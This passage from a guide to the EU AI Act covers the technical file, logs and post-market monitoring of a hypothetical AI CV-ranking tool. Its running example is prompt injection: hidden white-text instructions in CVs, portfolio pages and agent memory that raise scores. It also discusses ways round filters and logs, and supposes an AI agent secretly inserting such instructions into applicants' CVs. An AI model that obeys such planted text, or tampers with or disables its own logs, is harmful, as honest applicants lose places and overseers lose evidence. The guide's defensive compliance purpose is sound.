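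The best answer to this argument is the phrase "other relevant requirements". Resilience to attack is a requirement of Section 2, as the European Commission's text of Article 15(5) shows, and it is surely relevant to a tool that reads documents from strangers. This reading doesn't make 2(h) redundant, because 2(h) covers what the defences are and 2(g) covers whether they work. Article 13 also supports this reading. The instructions for use must give the level of cybersecurity that the provider tested for, which presupposes testing, and 2(g) covers "all" test reports. Article 11 requires the file as a whole to demonstrate compliance, which a list of filters can't do.

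The argument is open to challenge. The Act usually mentions accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together, so a lawyer could argue that the legislators left cybersecurity out of point 2(g) on purpose. No court has decided the question. But leaving attack tests out of the file would gain the provider very little, because under Article 21 an authority can make a reasoned request for all the information necessary to demonstrate conformity. The provider would then have to produce its tests or admit that it had none.

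Developers may arrive at the thin reading without any legal argument. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a start-up whose team classed cybersecurity among the requirements that its existing work already met. The company held a certificate under ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security, and the first action on the team's list was to document its existing measures. The list also included an AI threat model and regular penetration tests, but a less careful company might have stopped at the certificate, which doesn't show whether a model follows instructions hidden in white text.

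The checklist by Punzi and colleagues goes further than the wording of 2(h). It calls for a description of the system's vulnerabilities as well as its cybersecurity measures, and refers the provider to 21 more detailed questions on Article 15(5), one of which mentions hidden white text.

### A poor entry and a better one

A poor entry under 2(g) might consist of two sentences:

> We did comprehensive adversarial testing in line with industry best practice. The system proved robust, and we have appropriate safeguards in place.

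A reader can't check any of this, or even tell which version the firm tested. The table shows a better entry for the same tool, again with invented figures.

| Entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| **System:** versions 2.3 and 2.4 of the complete tool, from PDF upload to ranked list. The release records list the model, instructions, filters and text extractor. | Whether the firm tested the version now on sale, and whether any part has changed since. |
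| **Attacker:** a CV-writing service that sees scores and knows about the text comparison. Not covered: former employees who know the model's instructions. | Whether a likely attacker is missing. |
| **Success:** an instruction moves a CV into the top 30 of 400. Threshold: 2%, set on 6 December 2027. | Whether the definition fits the harm, and whether the firm chose its threshold before it saw the results. |
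| **Version 2.3, 10 to 21 January 2028:** three testers tried 40 wordings on 30 CVs each. 31 of 1,200 attempts succeeded (2.6%), 27 of them with one wording. | The arithmetic, the effort, and how far the result depends on a single attack. |
| **Response:** we did not release version 2.3. Version 2.4 adds a filter for text that addresses the software. | Whether the firm acted on a failed test. |
| **Version 2.4, 7 to 9 February 2028:** 2 of the same 1,200 attempts succeeded. Testers who knew about the filter tried 60 new wordings on 5 CVs each, and 1 of 300 attempts succeeded. | Whether the fix also works against people who try to get round it. |
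| **Remaining weakness:** some instructions in ordinary visible type still work. See the warning on page 4 of the instructions for use. | Whether employers received the same information. |
| **Records:** test log 2028-02-A, with its digital fingerprint. Report signed by R. Novak, 10 February 2028. | Whether anyone has altered the log, and whom to question about it. |

The January average of 2.6%, just over the 2% threshold, understates the risk because one wording worked on 27 of 30 CVs. Anyone who obtained that wording would succeed about nine times in ten.

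Repeating the 1,200 old attempts in February added little evidence, because the firm built the filter to stop them. The new wordings are a fairer test. One of the 300 new attempts succeeded, which would put the upper 95% limit on the success rate at about 1.6% if the attempts were independent. They weren't, because the testers used each wording five times. One of the 60 wordings worked at least once, which is compatible with up to about 8% of similar wordings working on at least one of five CVs.

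A reader can work all this out from the better entry and hold it against the firm. The firm's lawyers may dislike that, but an entry provides little evidence if nobody can criticise it.

### Limitations, metrics and standards

Point 3 covers the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", foreseeable unintended outcomes and the specifications for input data. It mentions accuracy but not security. The firm should still cover successful attacks here, because Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a tool that ranks a manipulated CV above better ones isn't achieving its purpose. The firm should describe the kinds of attack that still work, how often they work and who is likely to be harmed. The input specifications should list the file types the tool accepts and, as Punzi and colleagues suggest, what input it prohibits and how it detects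 violations.

Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. The firm can give its reasons for counting only moves into the top 30, not every rise in score. It should also state what this metric misses. An instruction that lifts a CV from 29th place to first does not count as a success, though the applicant gains a great deal if the recruiter reads only the first ten.

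Under point 5, the provider describes its risk management system in detail. The description should include the attackers from the threat model as risks, along with the risk that remains after the defences and the firm's reasons for accepting it. If the testers considered a corrupt recruiter but the risk register doesn't include one, a finding probably wasn't passed from one department to another.

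Point 6 is a history of relevant changes. For security, each entry should give the reason for the change and the attack results before and after it. Version 2.4's new filter belongs here even if it was a small piece of code.

Point 7, which covers the harmonised standards that the provider has applied, could also provide useful evidence of resistance to attack. A provider that has applied none must instead give "a detailed description of the solutions adopted" to meet Section 2, and list any other standards it used. Until the Official Journal lists a cybersecurity standard, the hiring firm therefore has to describe its solutions under Article 15(5) in detail, whatever it thinks 2(h) requires. Point 7 doesn't settle the argument about 2(g), because a solution isn't a test result. If the firm works from the draft prEN 18282, it should give the draft's date and the clauses it followed, since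 the final text may differ.

Once a cybersecurity standard is published in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it can name it under point 7 and leave out the detailed description otherwise required. That description may therefore disappear just when many readers expect better files, and they would then depend on point 2(g) for details of the provider's attack tests.

Point 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity. It contains no evidence about attacks, but a reader can compare its date and product version with those of the test reports. Point 9 covers the system for evaluating performance after release, including the post-market monitoring plan. The important part for attacks is how a complaint about a suspicious ranking leads to a new test and an updated file.

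### What employers need to know

Point 1 also includes the instructions for use, which every employer receives. Article 13 requires these to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. It is difficult to describe a security weakness in a way that meets all four requirements.

Besides the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity and the circumstances that could affect it, the instructions must cover:

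- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- specifications for input data, where appropriate;
- changes to the system that the provider planned at its initial conformity assessment;
- human oversight measures, such as how to handle a held-back CV;
- maintenance, including software updates and their frequency;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

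The firm has to assume that attackers will read the instructions. The CV-writing service from the threat model could download them with its trial account. But Article 13 contains no exception for embarrassing or dangerous information, so the firm can't simply leave out a known weakness that lowers the expected level of security.

The provider can leave out the wording that succeeded, because an employer only needs to know what kind of attack works, how often, and what to do about it. The warning might read: "Text that addresses the software can raise a CV's score, even if the text is visible. In February 2028, 1 of 300 attempts by skilled testers put a CV in the top 30. Read each CV before you invite the applicant, and send us any text of this kind." An attacker would learn little from this that they couldn't find online in a few minutes.

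Some weaknesses are harder to describe safely. Suppose the filter doesn't check page footers. Employers would benefit from knowing that, but applicants who read it could exploit it. The firm should repair the filter quickly and, until then, pass any CV with a footer to a recruiter without a score. It can then truthfully tell employers that the tool doesn't score such CVs. If the firm can't repair the weakness or limit the damage, it should consider whether the tool is ready for sale.

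Article 21 requires authorities, unlike employers, to keep confidential what they obtain from a provider, so the firm can give them the exact attack texts from its restricted annex. If an authority needs those texts to assess compliance, the firm can't withhold them on the grounds that disclosure is dangerous.

### Versions and later changes

The firm needs a release record for each version so that it can tie each attack result to the configuration tested. It can store these records in the version-control software its developers already use for code, and put the matching version number on every test report. Keeping these records from the start is much easier than reconstructing them later.

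Item 2(f) lets the provider describe *pre-determined changes*, which it plans before release, and how the system will stay compliant after them. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but a planned change usually doesn't count as a substantial modification. The article's express exemption for pre-determined changes covers only systems that continue to learn after release, which the hiring tool doesn't do. The firm therefore has to rely on the definition of substantial modification in Article 3, which excludes any change that was "foreseen or planned" unless it alters the intended purpose.

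That gives the firm a good reason to plan for security fixes. It might write: "We may add or tighten filters on CV text. After each change we rerun the stored attacks and ask testers to get round the new filter. We release the change only if fewer than 2% of attacks succeed and the filters hold back fewer than 2% of honest CVs." If somebody posts a new attack in March 2028, the firm can respond within days and show that it stayed within its plan. If the plan promised only "security updates as necessary", a reader couldn't tell whether a change was planned.

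An unplanned fix that only improves security is a harder case. It probably requires a new assessment only if it puts compliance in doubt. A filter that makes the tool more resistant to attack literally "affects" its compliance, but requiring a new assessment for that reason would discourage repairs. For a hiring tool, the firm does the new assessment itself, so an unnecessary one would take time but involve no outside fees.

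A supplier's update is more worrying. The definition covers a change to the system without specifying who makes it. If the supplier replaces its hosted model, the firm might be selling a substantially modified system without knowing it. Punzi and colleagues give replacement of the underlying model as an example of a potentially substantial modification, and ask how the provider prevents changes to an outside service from producing inconsistent results. The firm could run a small set of stored attacks every night and stop scoring if the results shift sharply.

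The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* offer little help. According to them, a system's evolution has in principle no legal implications, providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management, and a substantial modification may require a new assessment. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists more detailed guidelines among the Commission's planned publications.

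### Keeping the file for ten years

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, along with the declaration of conformity and the documents of the *quality management system*, the firm's written procedures for complying with the Act. If the hiring tool first goes on sale on 21 February 2028, the firm must keep these documents until February 2038. Test logs are part of the technical documentation under 2(g), so the firm must keep them for ten years too, whereas the minimum for logs from everyday use is six months.

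Article 18 doesn't specify whether the provider must keep old versions of the file. Because Article 11 requires an up-to-date file, a provider could replace the failed test of version 2.3 with the better result for version 2.4 and claim that it had kept "the technical documentation". The history of changes under point 6 and the words "all test reports" in point 2(g) weaken that claim. The firm should keep a dated copy of the whole file for every release, which takes almost no effort and protects the firm if anyone later accuses it of hiding a result.

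The firm keeps its test report for ten years, but a supplier may withdraw a hosted model within a year or two, and nobody could then repeat the test. The firm should therefore store the model's full responses as well as the scores. It should also use invented applicants in its attack tests, so that it doesn't have to store real people's CVs for a decade.

A firm of sixty people may not survive until 2038. Article 18 leaves each member state to decide how the documentation stays available after a provider goes bankrupt or closes, so access to the attack evidence could depend on where the firm is based.

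### One file for regulated products

A manufacturer whose AI system falls under a product law in Section A of Annex I, such as the rules on medical devices, draws up a single file for that law and the AI Act. This saves work and makes it easier to compare the results of attack tests with the product's listed hazards. For example, if testers can make a model that reads X-rays miss a diagnosis, a reader can check whether the file lists that missed diagnosis as a hazard to patients. With two files, each author might assume that the other had covered it.

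That file may later need to contain less, because a new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements of the AI Act, including those on documentation and cybersecurity, where a Section A law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. If it limits Article 15 for some products, the effect will depend largely on whether it treats general software security as equivalent to protection against poisoning and adversarial examples. The hiring tool isn't affected because it falls under Annex III.

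### The simplified form

The hiring firm is probably small enough to use the simplified form, but the Commission doesn't appear to have issued it as of early December 2026. The European Commission's text of Article 11 requires a firm that wants to simplify its Annex IV information to use that form, so for now the firm has to prepare an ordinary file.

The form may also help less than its name suggests. It simplifies how a firm presents the elements of Annex IV, but the file must still demonstrate compliance, so the firm needs its attack tests. Notified bodies must accept the form, but a hiring tool doesn't go through a notified body. National authorities may later inspect the tool, and Article 11 doesn't expressly require them to accept the form.

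National guidance partly fills the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published sixteen non-binding guides and checklists in December 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. One guide covers what goes in the technical documentation and how long to keep it, and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* are also meant to give the Commission's working group a basis for European guides, so following them now may save some rewriting later.

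### What the work costs, and where drafts fall short

Evidence from companies that have prepared these files is scarce. The start-up studied by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had about ten people in development and related roles, and it was preparing voluntarily because none of its products was high-risk. Jarvers was also its AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access but may have made colleagues more polite. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the text of the Act. In a 90-minute workshop in November 2025, eight staff members proposed and ranked ways to meet them, and the researchers followed three of the resulting actions for eight weeks.

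For the technical documentation, the governance officer interviewed three developers and drew architecture diagrams with them. This took about eight hours and covered only part of Annex IV, mainly item 2(c). The developers thought the documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about keeping it current. The company also hesitated to write more because the simplified form was not yet available and might require a different structure.

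The developers rated documentation as low in impact and high in effort, but rated work on performance, including cybersecurity, as high in both. Developers with these views might test the defences eagerly and then write up the results badly. A provider can reduce that risk by having its test software save each attempt automatically, so the developers only have to add the explanation.

Nobody in the study measured how much work a complete file takes. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues, which has 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, allows a rough estimate. At 15 minutes per question, answering them would take 122 hours, or about three working weeks, excluding any testing. This is only an order of magnitude, because some questions would take two minutes and others a month. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist with users in real projects.

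*TechOps* (2025) offers documentation templates improved through interviews with machine-learning engineers, data scientists, legal experts and auditors. Templates help a provider remember every heading, but they don't replace testing.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) had annotators assess sample documentation that a language model wrote about fictional systems. Their main criticism under Article 15 was that the samples didn't describe adequate continuous measures for keeping a system robust and secure, and often lacked active monitoring and technical fallbacks. Because the samples were artificial, the study can't show how often real providers' documentation has these gaps. But it suggests what to look for when a provider has used a language model to draft its file, which will probably be most of the time by 2028.

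## Designing the logs and keeping them

The technical file describes how the hiring tool behaved in tests, while the logs record how it treats real applicants. The firm has to design the logging before the first sale, so in 2027 it must guess what an investigator will want to know in 2029.

### What Article 12 requires

The 2026 amendment left Article 12 unchanged. The article's three purposes are still to identify risks, support the provider's post-market monitoring and let deployers monitor the system. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the first purpose also includes identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification.

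The first of these purposes covers many attacks, although attacks are not listed, because an applicant who manipulates the ranking may deprive someone else of fair treatment. The same purpose gives the firm a reason to record the exact version of the language model with every score, since an unannounced update by the supplier could be a substantial modification. The duty under Article 15(5) to detect and respond to attacks is a separate reason to keep logs.

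Article 12 requires a system to "technically allow" automatic recording, and other articles require companies to keep the logs it generates, but none of them expressly requires an employer to leave logging switched on. The firm can close this gap by not offering an off switch, or by requiring logging in the instructions for use, which employers must follow under Article 26(1).

The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. Their logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data "for which the search has led to a match", and the people who verified the result. A log that meets only this minimum keeps the image when an attacker impersonates somebody on the list, because the system finds a match. It omits the image an investigator would need when somebody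 on the list avoids a match by wearing make-up that confuses the system.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can request access to the logs that the provider controls.

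For the hiring tool, the records of a single application are spread across three companies. The firm's servers hold the score. The employer's recruitment software holds the recruiter's decision to invite or reject the applicant. The supplier of the language model may hold a copy of the request and the response, but it is neither the provider nor a deployer of the hiring tool, so neither article obliges it to keep them. The firm could negotiate access in its written agreement with the supplier, but it is simpler for the firm to save each request and response itself.

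US officials drew a similar lesson from the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. In a 2021 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, called logs "invaluable" for investigating such incidents and expressly included logs from systems that outside companies host.

Banks and insurers keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The EU's *RTS on ICT risk management framework* (2024), a set of technical rules for the financial sector, requires these firms to specify which events they log, how long they keep the logs and how they secure them. The logs must be detailed enough for the firms to detect anomalous activity. A bank that buys the hiring tool may therefore require more of the tool's logs than the AI Act does.

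### Two draft standards on logging

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 12 into detailed requirements. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including "an expected change" that does not occur. Under this definition, if the hiring tool's hidden-text filter normally holds back 60 CVs a day and then none for a week, the absence of held CVs is an event. It is worth recording because someone may have disabled the filter or found a way around it.

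The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to verify from the logs that the system conformed to the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. An attack can leave both conditions met. When the tool follows an instruction in white text, it is still version 2.4 and still ranking job applicants. A log could therefore provide traceability in this sense but be useless for investigating the attack.

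Under clause 5.2.2, the provider determines the appropriate level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. The first question in the draft's table of traceability levels is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. This rule is much better than a fixed number of months because it ties retention to how long it takes to discover the harm.

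The rule is harder to apply to hiring. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the victim is unaware of it, and an employer usually can't take a job back from one person and give it to another. But an honest applicant who drops to 31st place may never find out, so the retention period has no obvious end. The firm has to estimate when an employer is likely to become suspicious. The rule also covers only hazardous situations that the provider has identified, so if the risk assessment omits manipulated CVs, the retention period probably won't account for them either.

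Most of the technical detail is in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the specification and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act and creates the presumption of conformity. A provider will need both because prEN 18229-1 includes ISO/IEC 24970 in its requirements.

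Neither standard was final in early December 2026, as far as public records show. The European draft went out for enquiry on 28 May, more than fifteen months after its due date, and its catalogue entry lists publication for 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith, but its European edition is expected on 14 June 2027, two weeks after the standard that depends on it. If those dates hold, the hiring firm will have about eight months to adapt its logs before it starts selling.

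### What an investigator needs

Suppose the firm builds a minimal log that records the time, the employer's account, the application number, the tool's version and the score. This log is enough to count applications and find crashes. The table compares it with the information an investigator would need to reconstruct an attack.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | In the minimal log? |
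|---|---|---|
| CV file exactly as the applicant uploaded it | Whether it contains hidden text, and whether a newer filter would catch it | No |
| Extracted text | What the model actually read | No |
| Versions of the model, instructions, filters and extractor, with their settings | How to repeat the scoring under the same conditions | Only the tool's version number |
| Score and written reasons | Whether the model repeated phrases from a hidden instruction | Only the score |
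| Filter decisions | Whether the filter missed the text, or flagged it and somebody released the CV | No |
| Recruiter's actions | Whether the manipulated score affected anyone, and whether a person overrode it | No |
| Job advert and full ranked list | Which applicant lost a place, and whether the advert itself contained an instruction | Only the scores, which allow a partial reconstruction |

A firm needs to keep the text extracted from the CV because it may be unable to recreate that text after it updates the extractor. It also needs the CV file to tell whether the recruiter could see the instruction on the page.

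Following the international draft won't necessarily produce this richer log. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what the draft's clause on log content covers, and most of it concerns errors: error codes, severity, retries, fallback and recovery. A successful attack on the hiring tool produces no error, because the tool reads the CV and returns a score of 91 as it would for any other application.

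CEN's text of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to explain and justify, as applicable, how the provider chose which events to log. That explanation can show whether anyone considered attacks when designing the log. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason to store more in the first year than seems necessary.

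### An attack in January, a suspicion in September

On 15 January 2029 an applicant for an accounting job uploads a CV with a hidden instruction. She reaches the top 30, interviews well and starts work in April on six months' probation. By mid-September her manager has noticed that she can't do the accounts and asks the firm why its tool ranked her so highly. The firm keeps its logs for only six months, so it deleted the record of her application in July.

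The firm still has its technical file, including the release record for the version it was running in January. If the employer still has her original CV file, the firm can score it repeatedly with and without the hidden line, provided the supplier still offers the same model. If the average is 91 with the line and 58 without it, that is strong evidence that the instruction could have put her in the top 30, but it doesn't prove that it did. The firm no longer knows what the extractor passed to the model that day, whether the filter was working, or whether a recruiter moved her up by hand.

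If the employer's software kept only a converted copy of the CV, the white text may also be gone, which would probably end the investigation. Even with the original file, the firm can't identify the applicant in 31st place unless the employer saved the ranking.

If the remaining logs include the extracted text, the firm can now search them for the same wording. But they go back only to mid-March, and at 400,000 applications a year, that leaves about 80,000 from the start of the year that it can't search. It can't tell whether the accountant was the only applicant to use the trick or one of hundreds.

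The firm probably broke the law, though no court has considered the point. It met the six-month minimum, but the retention period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and six months seems too short for a tool that helps choose employees. Their shortcomings often emerge during probation, and recruitment, a notice period and probation can easily take nine months together. Keeping the logs for a year would have preserved the evidence in this case, and eighteen months would leave time for a slower discovery and an investigation.

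### How much to keep

Storage costs do little to justify a thin log here. If an average CV takes up 300 kilobytes, 400,000 CVs a year take up 120 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Companies that process video pay far more for storage, and CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging can also slow a system down.

Data protection is the more serious constraint. CVs contain names, addresses and career histories, and sometimes reveal a disability or trade union membership. NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, advises organisations as a rule to keep sensitive personal data out of logs, citing the EU data protection principle that an organisation may process only the personal data it needs. Copying every CV into the ordinary system log, where the whole engineering team can read it, would go against that advice. The firm could instead keep the CVs in a separate encrypted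 store that few people are authorised to read, and record only a reference in the log.

The firm might prefer to keep a hash, the digital fingerprint of a file, and delete the file. A hash can prove that a CV the employer produces in September is the one the applicant uploaded in January. But nobody can turn a hash back into the document, so it can't reveal a hidden instruction. It is also nearly useless for finding related attacks, because if a CV-writing service inserts the same sentence into 5,000 customers' CVs, each CV still has a different hash. A hash stored next to an application number is probably still personal data, so it doesn't remove the legal problem either. It would be more useful to save the text that is in the file but not visible on the page, which is usually short and is what an investigator wants.

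Sampling works well for finding common attacks, but it is a poor way to prepare for individual complaints. Suppose the firm keeps a random 10% of CVs in full and 200 manipulated CVs get through in a year. The sample will contain about 20 of them, which is plenty to discover the pattern. But when an employer asks about a particular accountant, there is a 90% chance the firm has deleted her file.

For this tool, a deliberate selection is better than a random one. Applicants attack it to reach the top 30, so the firm could keep every CV that gets there, plus every CV that the filter holds back. The top 30 of 400 are 7.5% of the files, and they include every attack that succeeds by the firm's own definition. For the rest, the firm could delete the file after six months and keep the score and rank for longer. This would disadvantage honest applicants, because a rejected person who complains after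 a year would find her CV deleted while the firm still has those of the top 30.

British guidance offers some comparison for the retention period, though it doesn't interpret EU law. *How long can we keep logs for?*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), tells law enforcement bodies to keep logs only as long as necessary but to allow for later investigations, which may take longer. The UK Ministry of Justice's security guideline *Accounting* sets a default limit of two years for security logs. Keeping a restricted set of CVs for eighteen months would fall within that limit. The firm should still record its reasons, since it may have to justify keeping the data to a regulator or explain to a court why it no longer has it.

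### Protecting logs from tampering

A recruiter who moves her cousin into the top 30 will want to delete the record of it. The Ministry of Justice therefore requires organisations to store logs so that nobody can easily manipulate them, especially the user whose actions they record. For the same reason, the firm's administrators shouldn't be able to rewrite the log of a product that might embarrass the firm.

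One common technique is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the function that computes the fingerprint, and hᵢ is the result. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute everything from entry 500 onwards, so the firm should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. Any later change to the entries it covers would then create a mismatch with the outsider's copy.

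The chain also helps with data protection. If it contains only the fingerprint of each CV, the firm can delete the CV when its retention period ends without invalidating the chain.

A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the tool wrote it, or that the tool recorded everything it should have. CEN's draft of prEN 18229-1 defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which requires more than preventing later changes. A log can become incomplete without anyone editing old entries. If it has a fixed size and overwrites its oldest records, an attacker with a trial account could upload junk CVs until the incriminating records are gone. The international draft requires providers to specify, where applicable, how the system reacts when log memory overflows. A sensible response would be to limit uploads and stop scoring before the tool loses any records.

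### Why a log doesn't identify an attack

A log entry such as "application 20317, score 91" looks the same for an excellent accountant and for an applicant whose CV contains hidden white text. A log records inputs, outputs and actions, but whether these amount to an attack depends on intent. An applicant who unknowingly used a CV template containing such text did not intend an attack.

CEN's draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has headings for "potential attack" and "adversarial attack" among the triggers for logging, but such a trigger works only if the system recognises the attack. If the firm's log contains no attack entries for a year, either nobody attacked the tool or the filter missed every attempt, and their absence alone doesn't show which.

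The labels can also mark honest applications as attacks. If the filter holds back 1.5% of honest CVs, as in the earlier example, 380,000 honest applications a year produce 5,700 of these false entries.

The firm should therefore record the facts for every application, whatever the filter decides, and keep its judgements separate. When an investigator concludes in September that a CV from January was an attack, she should add a new, dated entry and leave the old one unchanged. A later reader can then see what happened and when the firm understood it. Searching the logs for signs of attack is part of post-market monitoring. The stored CVs are still dangerous, because a language model used to check them for attacks may follow instructions in them.

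### Agents that call tools

Suppose the firm's next product is an agent, a language model that can take actions through other software. It reads a CV, opens the applicant's online portfolio, checks the recruiter's calendar and sends invitations by email. The hidden instruction may be on the portfolio page, so keeping a perfect copy of the CV would no longer be enough. Google's Antigravity agent failed in a similar way.

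Neither logging draft has a separate heading for agents, but CEN's 2025 text of ISO/IEC 24970 covers several things that logging them requires. It lists communication between a system and its components, the use of external data, and handoffs between AI systems as possible sources of log data. It also requires logging to enable traceability between multiple events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider that wants to log less could use any of these three conditions to justify it.

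For each step, the firm would need to record which tool the agent called, the exact request, the full response, and the account whose permissions it used. It should save the text of the web page, not just its address, because the applicant can change the page the next day or show the agent a different version from the one a recruiter sees. Each run needs its own identifier, and each step needs a reference to the step that led to it, because timestamps aren't enough to connect the steps when the agent processes 400 applications at once.

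Logs that save every request in full grow quickly, because agents commonly send the model everything they have read so far at each step. If an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 1,000 words, the model receives 1,000 words at the first step and 30,000 at the last, or 465,000 in total. A log of the full requests is more than fifteen times as long as one that stores each new piece of text once and refers back to it. The shorter log loses nothing as long as the references are correct.

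Even a complete log leaves the cause of a decision uncertain. It might show that the agent opened the portfolio at step 4 and invited the applicant at step 9, but she may simply have been a good candidate. The agent's written explanation is weak evidence, since a manipulated model can still produce a sensible one. The firm can repeat the run without the suspicious page and compare the results, but the calendar and the websites will have changed, so the firm has to replay the recorded responses. If the agent then takes a different path, it may request something that the log doesn't contain.

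Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. An instruction that enters those notes in January could affect a decision in September. A log that goes back only six months would then contain the decision but not its origin. The firm should record where each note came from and keep that record for as long as the note is in use.

An agent with broad permissions might also be able to change its own logs. CEN's draft leaves open whether AI systems can adapt their own logging as circumstances change. The firm should not allow this for logs it keeps as evidence about attacks, because an applicant who can instruct the agent could tell it to stop recording. A separate program should write the log, using an account the agent cannot access.

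## Monitoring the system after release and reporting incidents

Once employers start using the hiring tool, the firm no longer chooses which attacks the tool faces. Its tests covered the attacks its testers thought of in January 2028, and applicants will try others. Article 72 therefore requires the firm to keep monitoring the tool, and Articles 20 and 73 set out what it must do when it finds a problem.

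### What Article 72 requires

*Article 72*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, requires a provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. A support inbox doesn't meet that description. The article doesn't mention attacks, but the data must let the provider evaluate whether the AI system still complies with Section 2, which includes the duty to resist attack in Article 15(5). A plan that tracks only accuracy and bias doesn't monitor compliance with that duty.

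Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider's size matters indirectly, because monitoring is part of the quality management system, which Article 17 lets a provider scale to its organisation. Even a small provider must keep "the degree of rigour" that compliance requires, according to the amended text reprinted by the Future of Life Institute. A firm of sixty people can run a simpler monitoring system than a large firm, but the system must still detect common attacks.

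Employers hold the most useful data. The firm sees scores, but only an employer knows whom it hired and which hires couldn't do the job. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, which gives the firm no clear right to demand them. Article 26 does require employers to monitor the tool and tell the provider about risks, but that helps only after an employer has noticed something. The firm should put data sharing in its sales contract and ask for very little, such as an application number and a reason chosen from a menu ("experience in CV not genuine"), because a recruiter with 400 applications to get through won't write a detailed report.

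The provider's duty to monitor a system after release doesn't cover sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. A company that sells face recognition to the police may therefore learn least about attacks from the customers whose systems people have the strongest reasons to attack.

Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. This is surely relevant to the hiring tool, because many applicants write their CVs with a chatbot. If an applicant tells an AI agent to get her an interview, the agent might insert an instruction in her CV without telling her. It could also do this for thousands of applicants at once, wording the instruction slightly differently each time.

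No draft of the Commission's guidance and template for the monitoring plan appears to be public as of early December 2026. If the Commission meets its deadline of 2 September 2027, the hiring firm will have the template three months before the high-risk rules apply to its product. The July amendment abolished a binding template that would have come with a "list of elements to be included in the plan", according to the original text reprinted by the Future of Life Institute. That list would have made plans easier to compare if it had included attacks, but would have given providers an excuse to leave attacks out if it had not.

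### A plan that covers attacks

Until the guidance arrives, the firm has to write its own plan. The parts about attack might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Part of the plan | What the firm commits to |
|---|---|
| **Signals** | Each week we count the CVs that each filter holds back, the manipulations that a person has confirmed, the rankings that recruiters override, and the complaints. |
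| **Thresholds** | We investigate within two working days if confirmed manipulations double from one month to the next, or if a filter holds back less than half its usual share of CVs. |
| **New attacks** | Every three months, two testers who did not build the defences spend five days on attacks that we have not tried before, including any that others have published since the last test. |
| **Outside reports** | We publish an address for reports, answer within three working days, and give researchers a test account with invented applicants. |
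| **Corrective action** | We act if more than 2% of new attempts succeed, or if any single wording works on more than half of the CVs tested. Until we have a fix, we pass the affected kind of CV to recruiters without a score. |
| **Updating the file** | Within ten working days we add each confirmed technique to the risk assessment and the stored attacks. If the expected level of security has changed, we correct the instructions for use and tell employers. |

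The plan includes a threshold for a falling count because a filter that suddenly finds little may have stopped working, or attackers may have found a way round it. With only upper limits, either problem would look like an improvement.

The firm has a channel for outside reports because outsiders will find some attacks before it does. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to publish a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities and a policy on handling them. The AI Act has no such rule, though Article 72 mentions data from "other sources". The test account protects applicants as well as researchers, because someone who tests an attack on a real vacancy may push a real applicant out of the top 30.

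The row on corrective action puts *Article 20* into practice. A provider that has "reason to consider" that its system doesn't conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. One successful attack doesn't necessarily make a system non-compliant, so the firm needs to decide in advance how much evidence of problems would give it reason to act.

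Seven successes in 300 independent attempts give a measured rate above the 2% limit, which seems enough for "reason to consider". Statistical proof would require 11 successes in 300 before the firm could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was above the limit. Requiring that proof would set the bar too high, because the firm had to show before release that the rate was below 2%, and it would be strange to presume compliance after release until somebody proved the opposite. The separate trigger for a single wording covers an attack that barely changes the average but works nearly every time for anyone who obtains it.

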